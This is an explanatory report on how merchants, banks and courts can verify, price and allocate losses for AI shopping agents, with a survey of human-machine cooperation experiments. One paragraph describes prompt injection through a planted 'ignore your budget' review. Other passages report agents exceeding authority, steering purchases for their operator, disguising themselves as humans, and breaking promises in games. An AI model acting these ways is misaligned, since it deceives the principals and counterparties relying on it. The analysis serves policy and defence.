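# How banks, courts, merchants and other agents should respond when they know they are dealing with an AI agent

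## AI agents as customers, buyers and negotiators

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts for someone else, for example by comparing prices, bargaining with a seller, logging in to an account or paying a bill. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software that plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. Banks, courts, shops and private individuals now deal with such software, but most of their habits assume they are dealing with a human. Many websites tried to keep automated visitors out. A retailer with such defences now has to separate the bots it wants from the ones it doesn't, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*.

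AI agents still buy little. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026. Over the same shopping days a year earlier, Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Growth from this low base can be fast. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security firm that sells checks on shopping agents, counted a hundredfold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after the release of consumer agents such as Meta's Muse.

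AI agents also still often make mistakes when shopping. Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted, or failed to ask whether the television had to work with games. Such mistakes lead to returns and disputes for shops even when nobody has cheated.

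### Headphones for at most $200

Suppose Maya wants wireless headphones and tells an agent to buy a good pair for at most $200. The agent compares a few models and picks one that a web shop lists at $189. The shop's own agent answers questions and offers an extended warranty for another $20. Maya's agent accepts or declines the warranty and goes to the checkout, and Maya's bank receives a payment request.

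Maya is the principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. The shop, the shop's agent and the bank are counterparties, the parties her agent deals with. The agent's authority is what Maya has allowed it to do. It has authority to buy the headphones, but not to add the warranty, which would bring the total to $209.

An agent's authority rarely depends on a spending limit alone, though. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an instruction legally carries unstated permissions. Someone told to send a document overnight for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m., may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 post, but spending $150 would exceed their authority. Maya's instruction similarly leaves open whether the $200 includes tax and delivery, and whether the agent may buy a pair that the shop will not take back. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin,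 gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the traveller set, but with one hour between planes to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller can plausibly argue that she never authorised a ticket she could not use.

The terms "principal" and "authority" come from the law of agency, which developed around human representatives. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not "agents" in that legal sense. This section therefore uses the terms only to describe roles in a deal, without implying whom the deal binds.

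Parts of the example already exist. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet to some US subscribers. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network then issues a stand-in number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. With this wallet, Maya would see the $209 before she paid it. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Purchases could then go through without anyone reviewing them, and the preset limits, rather than Maya's approval, would have to stop unwanted ones.

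Shops have their own agents too. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's agent Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Agents can also complete a whole deal by themselves. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded 69 employees' belongings in 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no employee approved any of the deals.

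### Four questions about one visitor

A counterparty dealing with Maya's agent may want to know four things: whether it is software, whose software it is, whom it acts for, and what it is allowed to do. These questions should be kept separate because a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered, but people tend to treat them all as a single question of "identity".

When a shop detects that a visitor is software, the visitor could still be a customer's agent, a rival's bot collecting prices, or a reseller's bot about to buy all the stock. Restaurants already have this problem because bots book tables and resell them. Riedl and Desai point out that a restaurant may want to limit those bots and still welcome an agent that represents a returning guest. A rule based only on whether the visitor is software would either let in the resale bots or block the guest's agent.

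Suppose the shop also learns which company runs the agent. That company may run the same agent for millions of people, so its name would not identify Maya, but it matters because the operator can have its own interests. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because its operator has a deal with that seller. Maya would get her headphones within budget and never learn about the cheaper pair.

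The bank checked who Maya was when she opened her account, but that kind of check identifies the human, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) stresses, and does not show whether the agent now presenting itself is the one she configured. Often the bank or shop knows that Maya's account is in use but not that software is using it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that operate a website as if they were the user, in a way the service cannot detect. As a remedy, the paper proposes a login token that names both the user and the agent.

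Maya's name also doesn't reveal her $200 limit. Her card may have a limit of $5,000, so a payment of $800 would pass the bank's check on funds even though she never allowed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that ties each agent's permissions to a digital key. An entry might say that an agent can commit its principal to at most $10,000, in a particular market, until a particular date. A counterparty could look up these permissions, and a transaction outside them would fail just as a card payment over the limit fails. The registry would catch the $800 payment but not the hopeless flight connection, because nobody thought to write that condition down.

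Much of the technical literature divides the problem in a similar way. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action at hand. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, also treat identifying, authenticating and authorising an agent as separate problems. However, their planned project begins with agents inside a company and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind that shops encounter.

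### Declaration, detection and proof

The simplest way for a counterparty to learn that it faces an agent is for the agent to declare it, either in a chat message or in the line of a web request that names the software. But anyone can copy such a declaration. Some agents also publish an "agent card", a document listing what the agent can do and who operates it. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that no third party vouches for the contents, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever card it likes. The absence of a declaration doesn't show that a customer is human, either. Reid and colleagues observe that nobody can compel agents on the open internet to disclose what they are.

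The counterparty can also try to detect the agent from its behaviour, such as the pace of its clicks. This does not require the agent's cooperation, but it can mistake a careful agent for a person, or a person with an unusual browser for a bot. Detection also carries over the old assumption that automation is suspect. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to avoid inadvertently blocking agents, and calls for payment and risk systems that recognise legitimate agent purchases.

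The remaining way is to check a credential, which gives the counterparty a verified identity. An agent's operator can sign its web requests with a digital key, and a signed mandate can record what the principal allowed. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, uses such credentials to let the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the purchase. But a credential proves only what its issuer put into it and had grounds to know. For example, the operator's signature shows whose software the agent is, but the counterparty would need separate evidence of Maya's budget.

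The larger weakness of credentials at present is incomplete coverage. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents, but an agent that someone runs on a home computer has no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues conclude that significant portions of the agent population carry no verifiable identity. A shop that rejected every agent without a credential would therefore turn away honest customers, and if it assumed that every visitor without one was human, it would be wrong often enough to matter.

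### How an agent differs from a human customer

Speed is one way an AI agent differs from a human customer. Maya might visit three shops in an evening, but her agent can visit hundreds, and can repeat a mistaken order before anyone reads the first receipt. A bank that phones a customer about an odd payment relies on having time to make the call. Reid and colleagues advise firms to set hard limits on how fast their own agents act and how much they consume, like the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets. A counterparty could impose similar limits, though Reid and colleagues admit that choosing the thresholds is not easy.

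Many copies of one model can also make the same error. A shop can absorb the mistakes of human customers because they misread a product page in different ways and at different times, but the agents of a thousand customers may all be the same model reading the same page. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this effect with ten agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. For copies of the same model, ρ was 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing four model families lowered ρ to 0.40 and raised the equivalent number to only 2.2. These figures may not apply to shopping, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models share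 mistakes, more so when they come from the same company and when they are large. A shop with a misleading description should therefore expect many complaints at once.

AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. An agent receives both its principal's instructions and the shop's web page as text, and may fail to keep them apart. A person would disregard a product review that says "ignore your budget", but an agent might obey it. The text may come from the shop or from a stranger who wrote a review. The shop's own agent has the same weakness when it reads messages from customers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that one hostile text can mislead every agent built on the same model at once.

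Credentials also don't prevent prompt injection. *AI Identity* describes how hostile input can lead a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges against the wrong target. In Maya's case, a sentence in a review could make the agent buy the wrong headphones, even with a genuine signature, a real customer and a purchase within the $200 limit.

Finally, an AI agent cannot bear a loss itself, so the risk of one does not restrain it. A human buyer who spends $150 when authorized to spend $100 may have to pay the $50 difference, and Riedl and Desai note that human agents, unlike software agents, can face financial and even criminal penalties. The law also lets a third party who suffers a loss sue a human agent who exceeded his authority, which is one reason a seller need not investigate every purchasing clerk. When an AI agent exceeds its authority, the loss has to fall on Maya, the operator,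 the shop or the bank.

### What a counterparty can change

A shop or bank that knows its customer is an AI agent can adjust what it verifies, who bears a loss, and how far it trusts the agent. It can ask for more proof, or ask at a different time. For example, the shop might let any agent browse and ask Maya to confirm only at checkout, or only when the basket looks odd. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy that sets out which unknown counterparties a firm's agents may deal with, how much can be at stake, what proof is required, and when to withdraw.

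Liability terms determine who pays when the proof was missing or misleading. The shop can state in its terms that an order from Maya's agent counts as Maya's order, or it can ask the agent's operator to promise to cover mistakes. Goodwin expects large merchants to be able to shift the risk of authorisation disputes to the platform by contract, and small merchants to have less bargaining power. It advises both to show clear terms, including refund rules, to the user as well as the agent.

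Trust covers access, price and generosity. Shops already disagree on access. PYMNTS reports that an agent can buy from QVC from start to finish, whereas Amazon shuts out other companies' agents and is developing its own. The fashion group Tapestry lets shoppers buy its goods through Google's AI tools but bars agents from the checkout on its own site. Differences in price and generosity are harder to see. The shop's agent could offer Maya's agent a discount, or hold out for more because it expects a weak bargainer. If the shop learns of the $200 ceiling, it has a reason to quote $199 for the $189 pair. The returns desk could forgive a mistaken order from a person but refuse the same favour to software.

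One adjustment can partly replace another. A seller who has a bank's guarantee of payment needs to know little about the buyer, which is how online shops have long served strangers. That guarantee may be enough for a $189 sale, but it helps much less in a negotiation that runs for days before any payment. Riedl and Desai think a malicious principal could let an agent make promises in such a negotiation and then back out of the ones that turn out badly.

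## When it pays to treat an agent differently

A shop could demand proof of authority from every AI agent, but checking costs money and puts off some customers. A check is worth making when

chance that the order is unauthorised × share of such orders that the check catches × loss per order > cost of the check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of agents' orders are unauthorised, a $0.50 check catches 80% of these, and the shop loses the full price of any it misses. Checking a $100 order then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.80 on average, which is more than the check costs. Checking a $40 order saves only $0.32. The break-even price is $62.50, so Maya's order for $189 headphones is worth checking.

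Accident law has a similar formula. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) trace it to the judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1947 that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost them less than the probability of the accident times the harm. They apply the formula to each additional precaution. If a shop adds a second check that catches 80% of the bad orders the first one missed, it saves only $0.16 on a $100 order, so the second check is not worth another $0.50.

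The shop should decide differently for an AI agent only if one of these quantities is different. The loss may well be larger. If an agent repeats a mistaken $40 order ten times before anybody notices, the loss is $400, and a check that stops the whole run saves $3.20 on average. Checking may also cost less, because software can present a signed mandate instantly, while a human customer has to find her phone.

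The formula leaves out false alarms. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on whether agents should act on stored information, verify it first or not act, proves that verification is wasted if no result could change the decision. Suppose the shop's check also wrongly flags 20% of good orders, and the shop makes a $20 profit on any sale. Out of 1,000 orders, the check flags 8 of the 10 bad ones and 198 of the 990 good ones, so only about 4% of flagged orders are bad. Accepting a flagged $100 order costs about $4 on average, while refusing it costs the $20 profit. The shop should accept even flagged orders, so the check isn't worth paying for.

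*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that a platform that used behaviour to filter out AI-generated activity would also have to ban legitimate but average people. It predicts that platforms will verify identity instead.

### Declare or disguise

How shops treat declared agents also affects whether agents declare themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a completed task is worth $10 to the principal. Websites refuse 20% of declared agents but only 1% of agents disguised as human visitors. They later catch 5% of the disguised agents and impose a penalty F. The average payoffs are:

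- declaring: 0.80 × $10 = $8.00
- disguise: 0.99 × $10 − 0.05 × F = $9.90 − 0.05F

Declaring is at least as good as disguise if 0.05F is at least $1.90, so the penalty F must be at least $38, almost four times the value of the task. If being caught also undoes the purchase, the necessary penalty falls to about $28. The assumed 20% refusal rate is realistic, since *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused declared agents.

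In general, the penalty must be at least the average gain from disguise (the value of the task times the difference in refusal rates) divided by the chance of being caught. If one disguised agent in 20 is caught, the penalty must be at least 20 times that gain. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe the same correction for damages, where courts should double what each plaintiff receives if only half of all victims sue.

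Websites can lower the necessary penalty by catching more disguised agents or by refusing fewer declared ones. If they refused 6% of declared agents instead of 20%, a $10 penalty would be enough. Refusing fewer is probably easier, because a shop controls its own refusal policy but may not be able to improve detection much. However, one shop that refuses fewer agents has limited influence, because an agent that doesn't know the shop's policy will go by how websites treat declared agents on average.

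Someone also has to be able to collect the penalty. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it business. At any time, the agent can keep serving clients honestly, or take part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again under a new name. Reputation keeps it honest only if the future income it would lose, plus the cost of starting again, is more than it could take. A better reputation raises the income the agent would lose, but it also raises the amount it could take, because clients entrust it with more money.

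A $38 penalty on an agent's name therefore doesn't deter an operator who can replace that name for $1. The penalty has to reach the operator or the principal, or come out of a deposit paid in advance. Gatta and colleagues find that deposits can deter cheating but also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort honest agents put into quality. Their results come from a model, not from data on actual agent markets.

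### Why a copied label carries little information

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder or more expensive for those who lack that quality. In Michael Spence's example from the 1970s, a degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to complete. But a dishonest agent can write "I am acting for a paying customer" just as easily as an honest one, and if both do, the shop learns nothing from it.

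Suppose 90% of the agents visiting a shop are authorised. If every agent displays the same label, an agent with the label still has a 90% chance of being authorised. Now suppose that 80% of authorised agents can present a signed mandate, and that 5% of unauthorised agents can present one that is stolen or misused. Out of 1,000 agents, 720 authorised and 5 unauthorised agents present a mandate, so an agent with a mandate is authorised 99.3% of the time. A missing mandate is a reason for caution, although 180 of the 275 agents without one (65%) are still authorised.

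*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people choosing between AI products of unknown quality. Without disclosure, they will pay only what a product of average quality is worth to them. If there are enough bad products, that amount falls below the price, and people stop buying the good ones too. Honest agents face a similar risk, because a shop that cannot tell agents apart will treat them all as the average agent deserves.

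A shop should offer better terms to agents that present a mandate, because an agent can hide a genuine mandate but can't easily forge one. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models this kind of limit as a list of which types of agent can imitate which others. A capable agent, for instance, can deliberately perform badly, but an incapable one can't necessarily fake a good performance. A shop that penalises agents for admitting that they are software gives them a reason to hide it.

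*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes a reverse CAPTCHA, a test that website visitors pass by showing that they use a language model. This could keep simple scripts from using up capacity meant for AI agents. But a reseller's bot that runs on a language model would pass as easily as Maya's agent, because the test doesn't check an agent's authority.

### Terms that only authorised agents accept

In signalling, the agent chooses what to reveal, whereas in screening the shop moves first by offering terms that suit only the agents it wants. A shop could, for example, offer a fast checkout to any agent that leaves a $50 deposit, which the shop keeps if the order turns out to be unauthorised. Suppose the fast checkout is worth $5 to each principal. If the shop wrongly keeps the deposit on 1% of authorised orders, an honest principal loses $0.50 on average and accepts. If the shop correctly keeps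 it on 80% of unauthorised orders, a dishonest principal loses $40 on average and declines.

The deposit works only if the shop usually finds out about unauthorised orders. If it found out about 5% of them, a dishonest principal would lose $2.50 on average and accept the offer. The deposit would have to exceed $100 to deter him, and many honest customers would not want to tie up that much money for a pair of headphones.

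Card networks also screen agents, starting with the companies behind them. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register and to verify the user's instruction, according to Goodwin.

A simpler option is to charge a fee. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make searching and contracting easier but also to cause congestion. A job application or an offer to buy used to show some interest because it took effort, but agents can now send thousands. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with new barriers, such as a charge for each post. They also point to Cloudflare, which manages website traffic and lets sites charge agents for each page they collect. Such fees make agents pay for the load they cause, but they favour whoever values access most. A reseller who expects to make $50 on every pair of headphones will readily pay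 a $1 fee that Maya would resent.

### Who should bear the loss

Suppose Maya's agent ignores her limit and spends $800, and nobody can recover the money. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that when any of several parties could have prevented an accident, the one who could have done so most cheaply should pay. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if bargaining were free, the parties would agree in advance that this "cheapest cost avoider" should take the precaution. Maya, the shop and the bank cannot negotiate over every possible mishap, so courts should assign the loss as if they had made that agreement.

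Maya can prevent some losses with little effort by stating her limit clearly and reading a confirmation before she approves it. But she can't inspect the agent's software or find an instruction hidden in a product review. US law also typically caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card payments at $50, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Douglass argued in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (2009) that such protection almost certainly makes some cardholders less careful. He cited a survey in which 37% of Canadians did not cover their PIN even when they thought somebody could see it, but the survey doesn't show that protection from losses caused this carelessness.

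For overspending, the agent's provider is probably the cheapest avoider. It has access to both the instruction and the order, and can build one spending limit for all its users. To use invented figures, a limit that costs $1 million and covers 10 million orders would cost $0.10 per order, compared with $0.50 for the shop's check. The case for holding the provider responsible is weaker for errors it could not have predicted. *Governing AI Agents* questions whether foreseeability of harm, the usual legal test, suits software this unpredictable. It suggests a higher standard of care for agents built for one domain, which would give the provider of a specialised shopping agent less excuse than the provider of a general assistant.

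The shop is better placed to deal with problems on its own pages. It can correct a misleading description or delete a review containing a planted instruction, which takes less work than having every agent defend itself. But it cannot enforce a $200 limit that nobody told it about. The bank sees payments to many shops. It can stop the fifth identical payment in a minute, or issue a card number that works only up to $200, but it usually can't tell whether the agent bought the right headphones.

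The cheapest avoider therefore depends on the type of error, and sometimes more than one party needs to take care. Splitting losses in fixed shares is a poor solution. If the shop bears half the losses, a $0.50 check that prevents $0.80 of expected losses saves it only $0.40, so it won't make the check. If the provider always paid in full, Maya would have no financial reason to be careful. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that making the injurer pay unless the victim was careless can give both sides the right incentive to take care, provided that courts set the right standard of care. Under that rule, the provider would pay for the $800 order unless Maya had been careless, for example by approving it without reading the total.

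Card payments show that such incentives can work. Cooper and Zywicki's *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* describes how US card networks spread chip cards by making merchants or card issuers that did not adopt them liable for fraud losses. But an earlier scheme for online payments, which asked shoppers for a password and moved fraud losses from shops to card issuers, struggled. Douglass explains that issuers had little reason to promote it, because doing so would have annoyed their customers and left issuers with losses that shops had been bearing. Banks could resist signed mandates for the same reason if the mandates also shift losses from shops to banks.

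The parties who write the rules may not be trying to minimise losses. Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, argues that powerful card networks often put fraud losses on whoever is least sensitive to price, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* is more favourable to private rules. It argues that any single party is highly unlikely to be the cheapest avoider of fraud losses, and doubts that an outside public body could coordinate prevention better than the industry. AI agents make coordination harder because they involve more parties. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects model developers to join consumers, payment firms and merchants in disputes over who pays.

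### One rule for all agents, or proof from each

A counterparty can treat AI agents as a class, for example by refusing them all or checking every order, or it can judge each agent by what it proves about itself. Treating them as a class is easy and requires no credentials. It also makes sense for risks that most agents share, such as prompt injection or many copies of a model making the same mistake. For example, it is reasonable to limit how fast any agent can act.

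The check-cost rule shows when a signed mandate is worth having. Suppose 1% of orders from humans and 2% of orders from agents are unauthorised, and the check again catches 80% of them for $0.50. The shop should then check human orders above $62.50 and agent orders above $31.25. If only 0.2% of orders with a signed mandate are unauthorised, it should check those orders only above $312.50. An agent with a mandate could then buy Maya's headphones with less checking than a human customer. The savings from fewer checks have to cover the cost of issuing and reading mandates. A shop that sells only $15 cables would have no use for them, because a $15 order is too small to be worth checking even without a mandate.

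Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare three rules for agents that operate their users' accounts. The first lets the platform exclude any agent. This helps it protect its systems and other users' privacy, but discourages investment in agents, because a developer who has adapted an agent to the platform can then be locked out or forced to hand over part of the gains. The second lets users bring any agent they like. This encourages investment, but gives the agent's developer too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to strangers.

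Zhang and Xu's third rule protects only certified agents. The requirements include clear user authorisation, auditable records and traffic limits. A platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is software, but it can exclude uncertified ones. In their simulations, this rule loses less value than the other two, although they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate any real dispute. They also find that platform control can be better where security or other people's privacy matters most. The case for admitting certified agents is therefore stronger at a shop's checkout than on a social network full of private messages.

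Platforms may also have commercial reasons to exclude all agents. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, note that platforms see outside agents as taking value without sharing the costs, while agent providers see the restrictions as attempts to limit competition. Excluding agents may not work well. Even if a platform requires a login, a person can log in and then start an agent, and can open another account if the platform bans the first.

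Asking each agent to prove it has a mandate would also make declaring more attractive. If websites refused only 2% of declared agents with a mandate, and still refused 1% of disguised agents, the penalty needed to make declaring the better choice on a $10 task would fall from $38 to $2. Agents that cannot get a mandate would still face the general rule.

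## Cooperation games with partners labelled as machines

People dealing with other people often give up some money to be fair or to return a favour. Psychologists and economists use games with small cash prizes to test whether people still do this when they believe their partner is a machine. Many experiments find that people cooperate less with machines, a drop known as the machine penalty. Its size varies greatly, and some experiments find no penalty.

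### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

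If the players meet repeatedly, even a selfish player may do better by cooperating. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, which means four more rounds on average. A player who defects gains 7 points at once. If the partner then never cooperates again, the defector loses 13 points in every later round, or 52 on average. A one-off game has no later rounds, so a player always earns less by cooperating than by defecting.

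In the trust game, the players move one after the other. In one version, the first player can stop the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. This is a little like an online purchase in which the customer pays first and the shop then decides whether to send the goods. The first player has to guess what the second will do, but the second already knows that the first has cooperated.

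### Algorithm exploitation in the United States and Japan

In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that people were keen to exploit cooperative AI, which they called "algorithm exploitation". Their 604 American participants each played one of these two games once, online, for a bonus of up to $2. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 people in Japan. About half the participants in each country played with another person. The others were told their partner was an AI being developed to weigh the outcomes of its decisions much as humans do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

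| Share of players who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The American results count against the idea that the machine penalty arises because people doubt a machine will return their cooperation. First players trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human. Second players chose after the AI had already cooperated, so they had nothing to doubt, but 66% of them took the 100 points, compared with 25% of those with a human partner. Among Americans who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 54% cooperated with the AI, compared with 71% with a human. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*,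 conclude that people can expect a machine to cooperate without feeling obliged to cooperate in return.

In Japan, the gap in cooperation between human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance in both games. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size it observed, so some algorithm exploitation may exist in Japan too. The trust game provides better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, but in the prisoner's dilemma the difference between the countries could also be due to chance. The study does not show that culture is the cause, since the two countries differ in many other ways.

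Guilt may explain part of the difference. Players who had taken advantage of a cooperative partner rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI, about the same as Japanese players who had exploited a human. But players gave these ratings after the game, so the ratings can't show that guilt, or the lack of it, caused their choices.

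Other research suggests that people feel less towards machines. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes brain-imaging studies in which a region linked to thinking about other minds was active when people played against humans but not against simple programs. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared human partners with machines that performed equally well. People were less generous to machines and felt less guilt or moral concern towards them. However, they were about as willing to rely on machines as on humans, and their strategic choices in economic games did not differ significantly on average.

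### Who receives the machine's earnings

In Karpus and colleagues' games, nobody received the AI's points. Players may have felt little guilt because they saw no victim. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, 2023) tested this by varying what they told people about the machine's earnings.

Their experiment had 1,198 American participants, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. Some decision makers chose between two ways of dividing money with a passive partner. Others did so after the partner had chosen to let them decide, which could be kind or unkind. Each person made 30 choices, one of which counted for payment, and earned £2.23 on average for about nine minutes.

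| What participants knew about their partner | Sharing rate |
|---|---|
| A human | 29.9% |
| A machine whose earnings go to another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine whose earnings go to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine whose earnings go to nobody | 9.4% |

Telling people that another participant would receive the machine's earnings closed almost two thirds of the gap between how they treated a human partner and how they treated a machine whose earnings were unexplained. People also returned a machine's favours about as strongly as a human's when a human benefited from its earnings, but hardly returned the machine's favours when no human did.

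The sharing rates at the bottom of the table may be low because giving money to a machine that passes it to nobody is a waste, rather than because people are hostile to machines. Telling people that the machine keeps its earnings hardly raises the rates, perhaps because they don't think it has any use for the money. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* found that people don't believe bots want money, but do believe bots are programmed to act as if they did. Even a machine with a human beneficiary got less than a human partner did, though, so dealing through a machine seems to make people somewhat less generous.

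When people don't know who receives a machine's earnings, they may believe whatever suits them. Among the players who had no information about this, 42% said nobody received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had nothing to gain from the answer, and only 18% gave that answer.

Of the 160 earlier experiments that von Schenk and colleagues examined, 132 did not explain what happened to the machine's earnings, so they may exaggerate the penalty for a shopping agent, which normally acts for a person. This also gives Maya's agent a reason to mention her, since an employee dealing with software may not otherwise think of the customer left with the wrong headphones.

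### Fair agents and agents that always cooperate

People might also exploit machines because they expect them to be lenient. If so, an agent that sometimes refuses to cooperate should do better than one that always cooperates. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on GPT-4 with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. Students earned an average of 63 yuan, or about $9.

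Wang and colleagues gave the agents one of three personas. Selfish agents cared only about their own score. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner and almost always cooperated. Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on their own. In the main part of the experiment, the students knew from the start whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines".

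Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students, and the difference of 0.11 standard deviations could be chance. They cooperated less with cooperative agents (by 0.52 standard deviations) and much less with selfish ones (by 0.97). But they rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, so distrust can't explain why they cooperated less with those agents.

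The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues suggest that this made the agents seem more like people, who cooperate but stop if others don't. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the agents' personas could also have affected their messages. Students still broke more promises to fair agents than to humans.

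Wang and colleagues did not test humans who always cooperate, and people might exploit them too. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports a closer comparison from two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simple program that the researchers described as either a bot or a human. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played "tit for tat", copying the participant's last move.

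The bot label reduced the odds of cooperation by 65% in the first experiment and 48% in the second. When the program always cooperated, participants who thought it was a bot increasingly took advantage of it, compared with those who thought it was human. Unconditional cooperation therefore seems to leave a machine more open to exploitation than a person. This can't fully explain the drop in cooperation, because in the second experiment the label also sharply reduced cooperation with programs that played tit for tat, which punish every defection.

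A simulation in *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that generous machines can also invite free-riding from partners who have no prejudice against them. When a group had to avoid a likely disaster together, its adaptive members contributed less if artificial members were already contributing enough. The adaptive members were only copying whichever strategy earned most.

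### Hidden bots and bots that talk

If the label causes the penalty, an agent could try to avoid the penalty by not disclosing that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People played with a bot or a human, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. This separated the effect of the label from the effect of the bot's play. As Yasseri and colleagues recount, the bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned that they were playing with bots.

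Newer experiments with language models have produced mixed results on whether disclosure still reduces cooperation. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), Dvorak and colleagues found in 2024 that people became less trusting, fair and cooperative across several games when they learned that the other player was GPT. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got the same main results when they repeated their experiment with students who knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". The selfish and always-cooperative agents still did poorly when the label was hidden.

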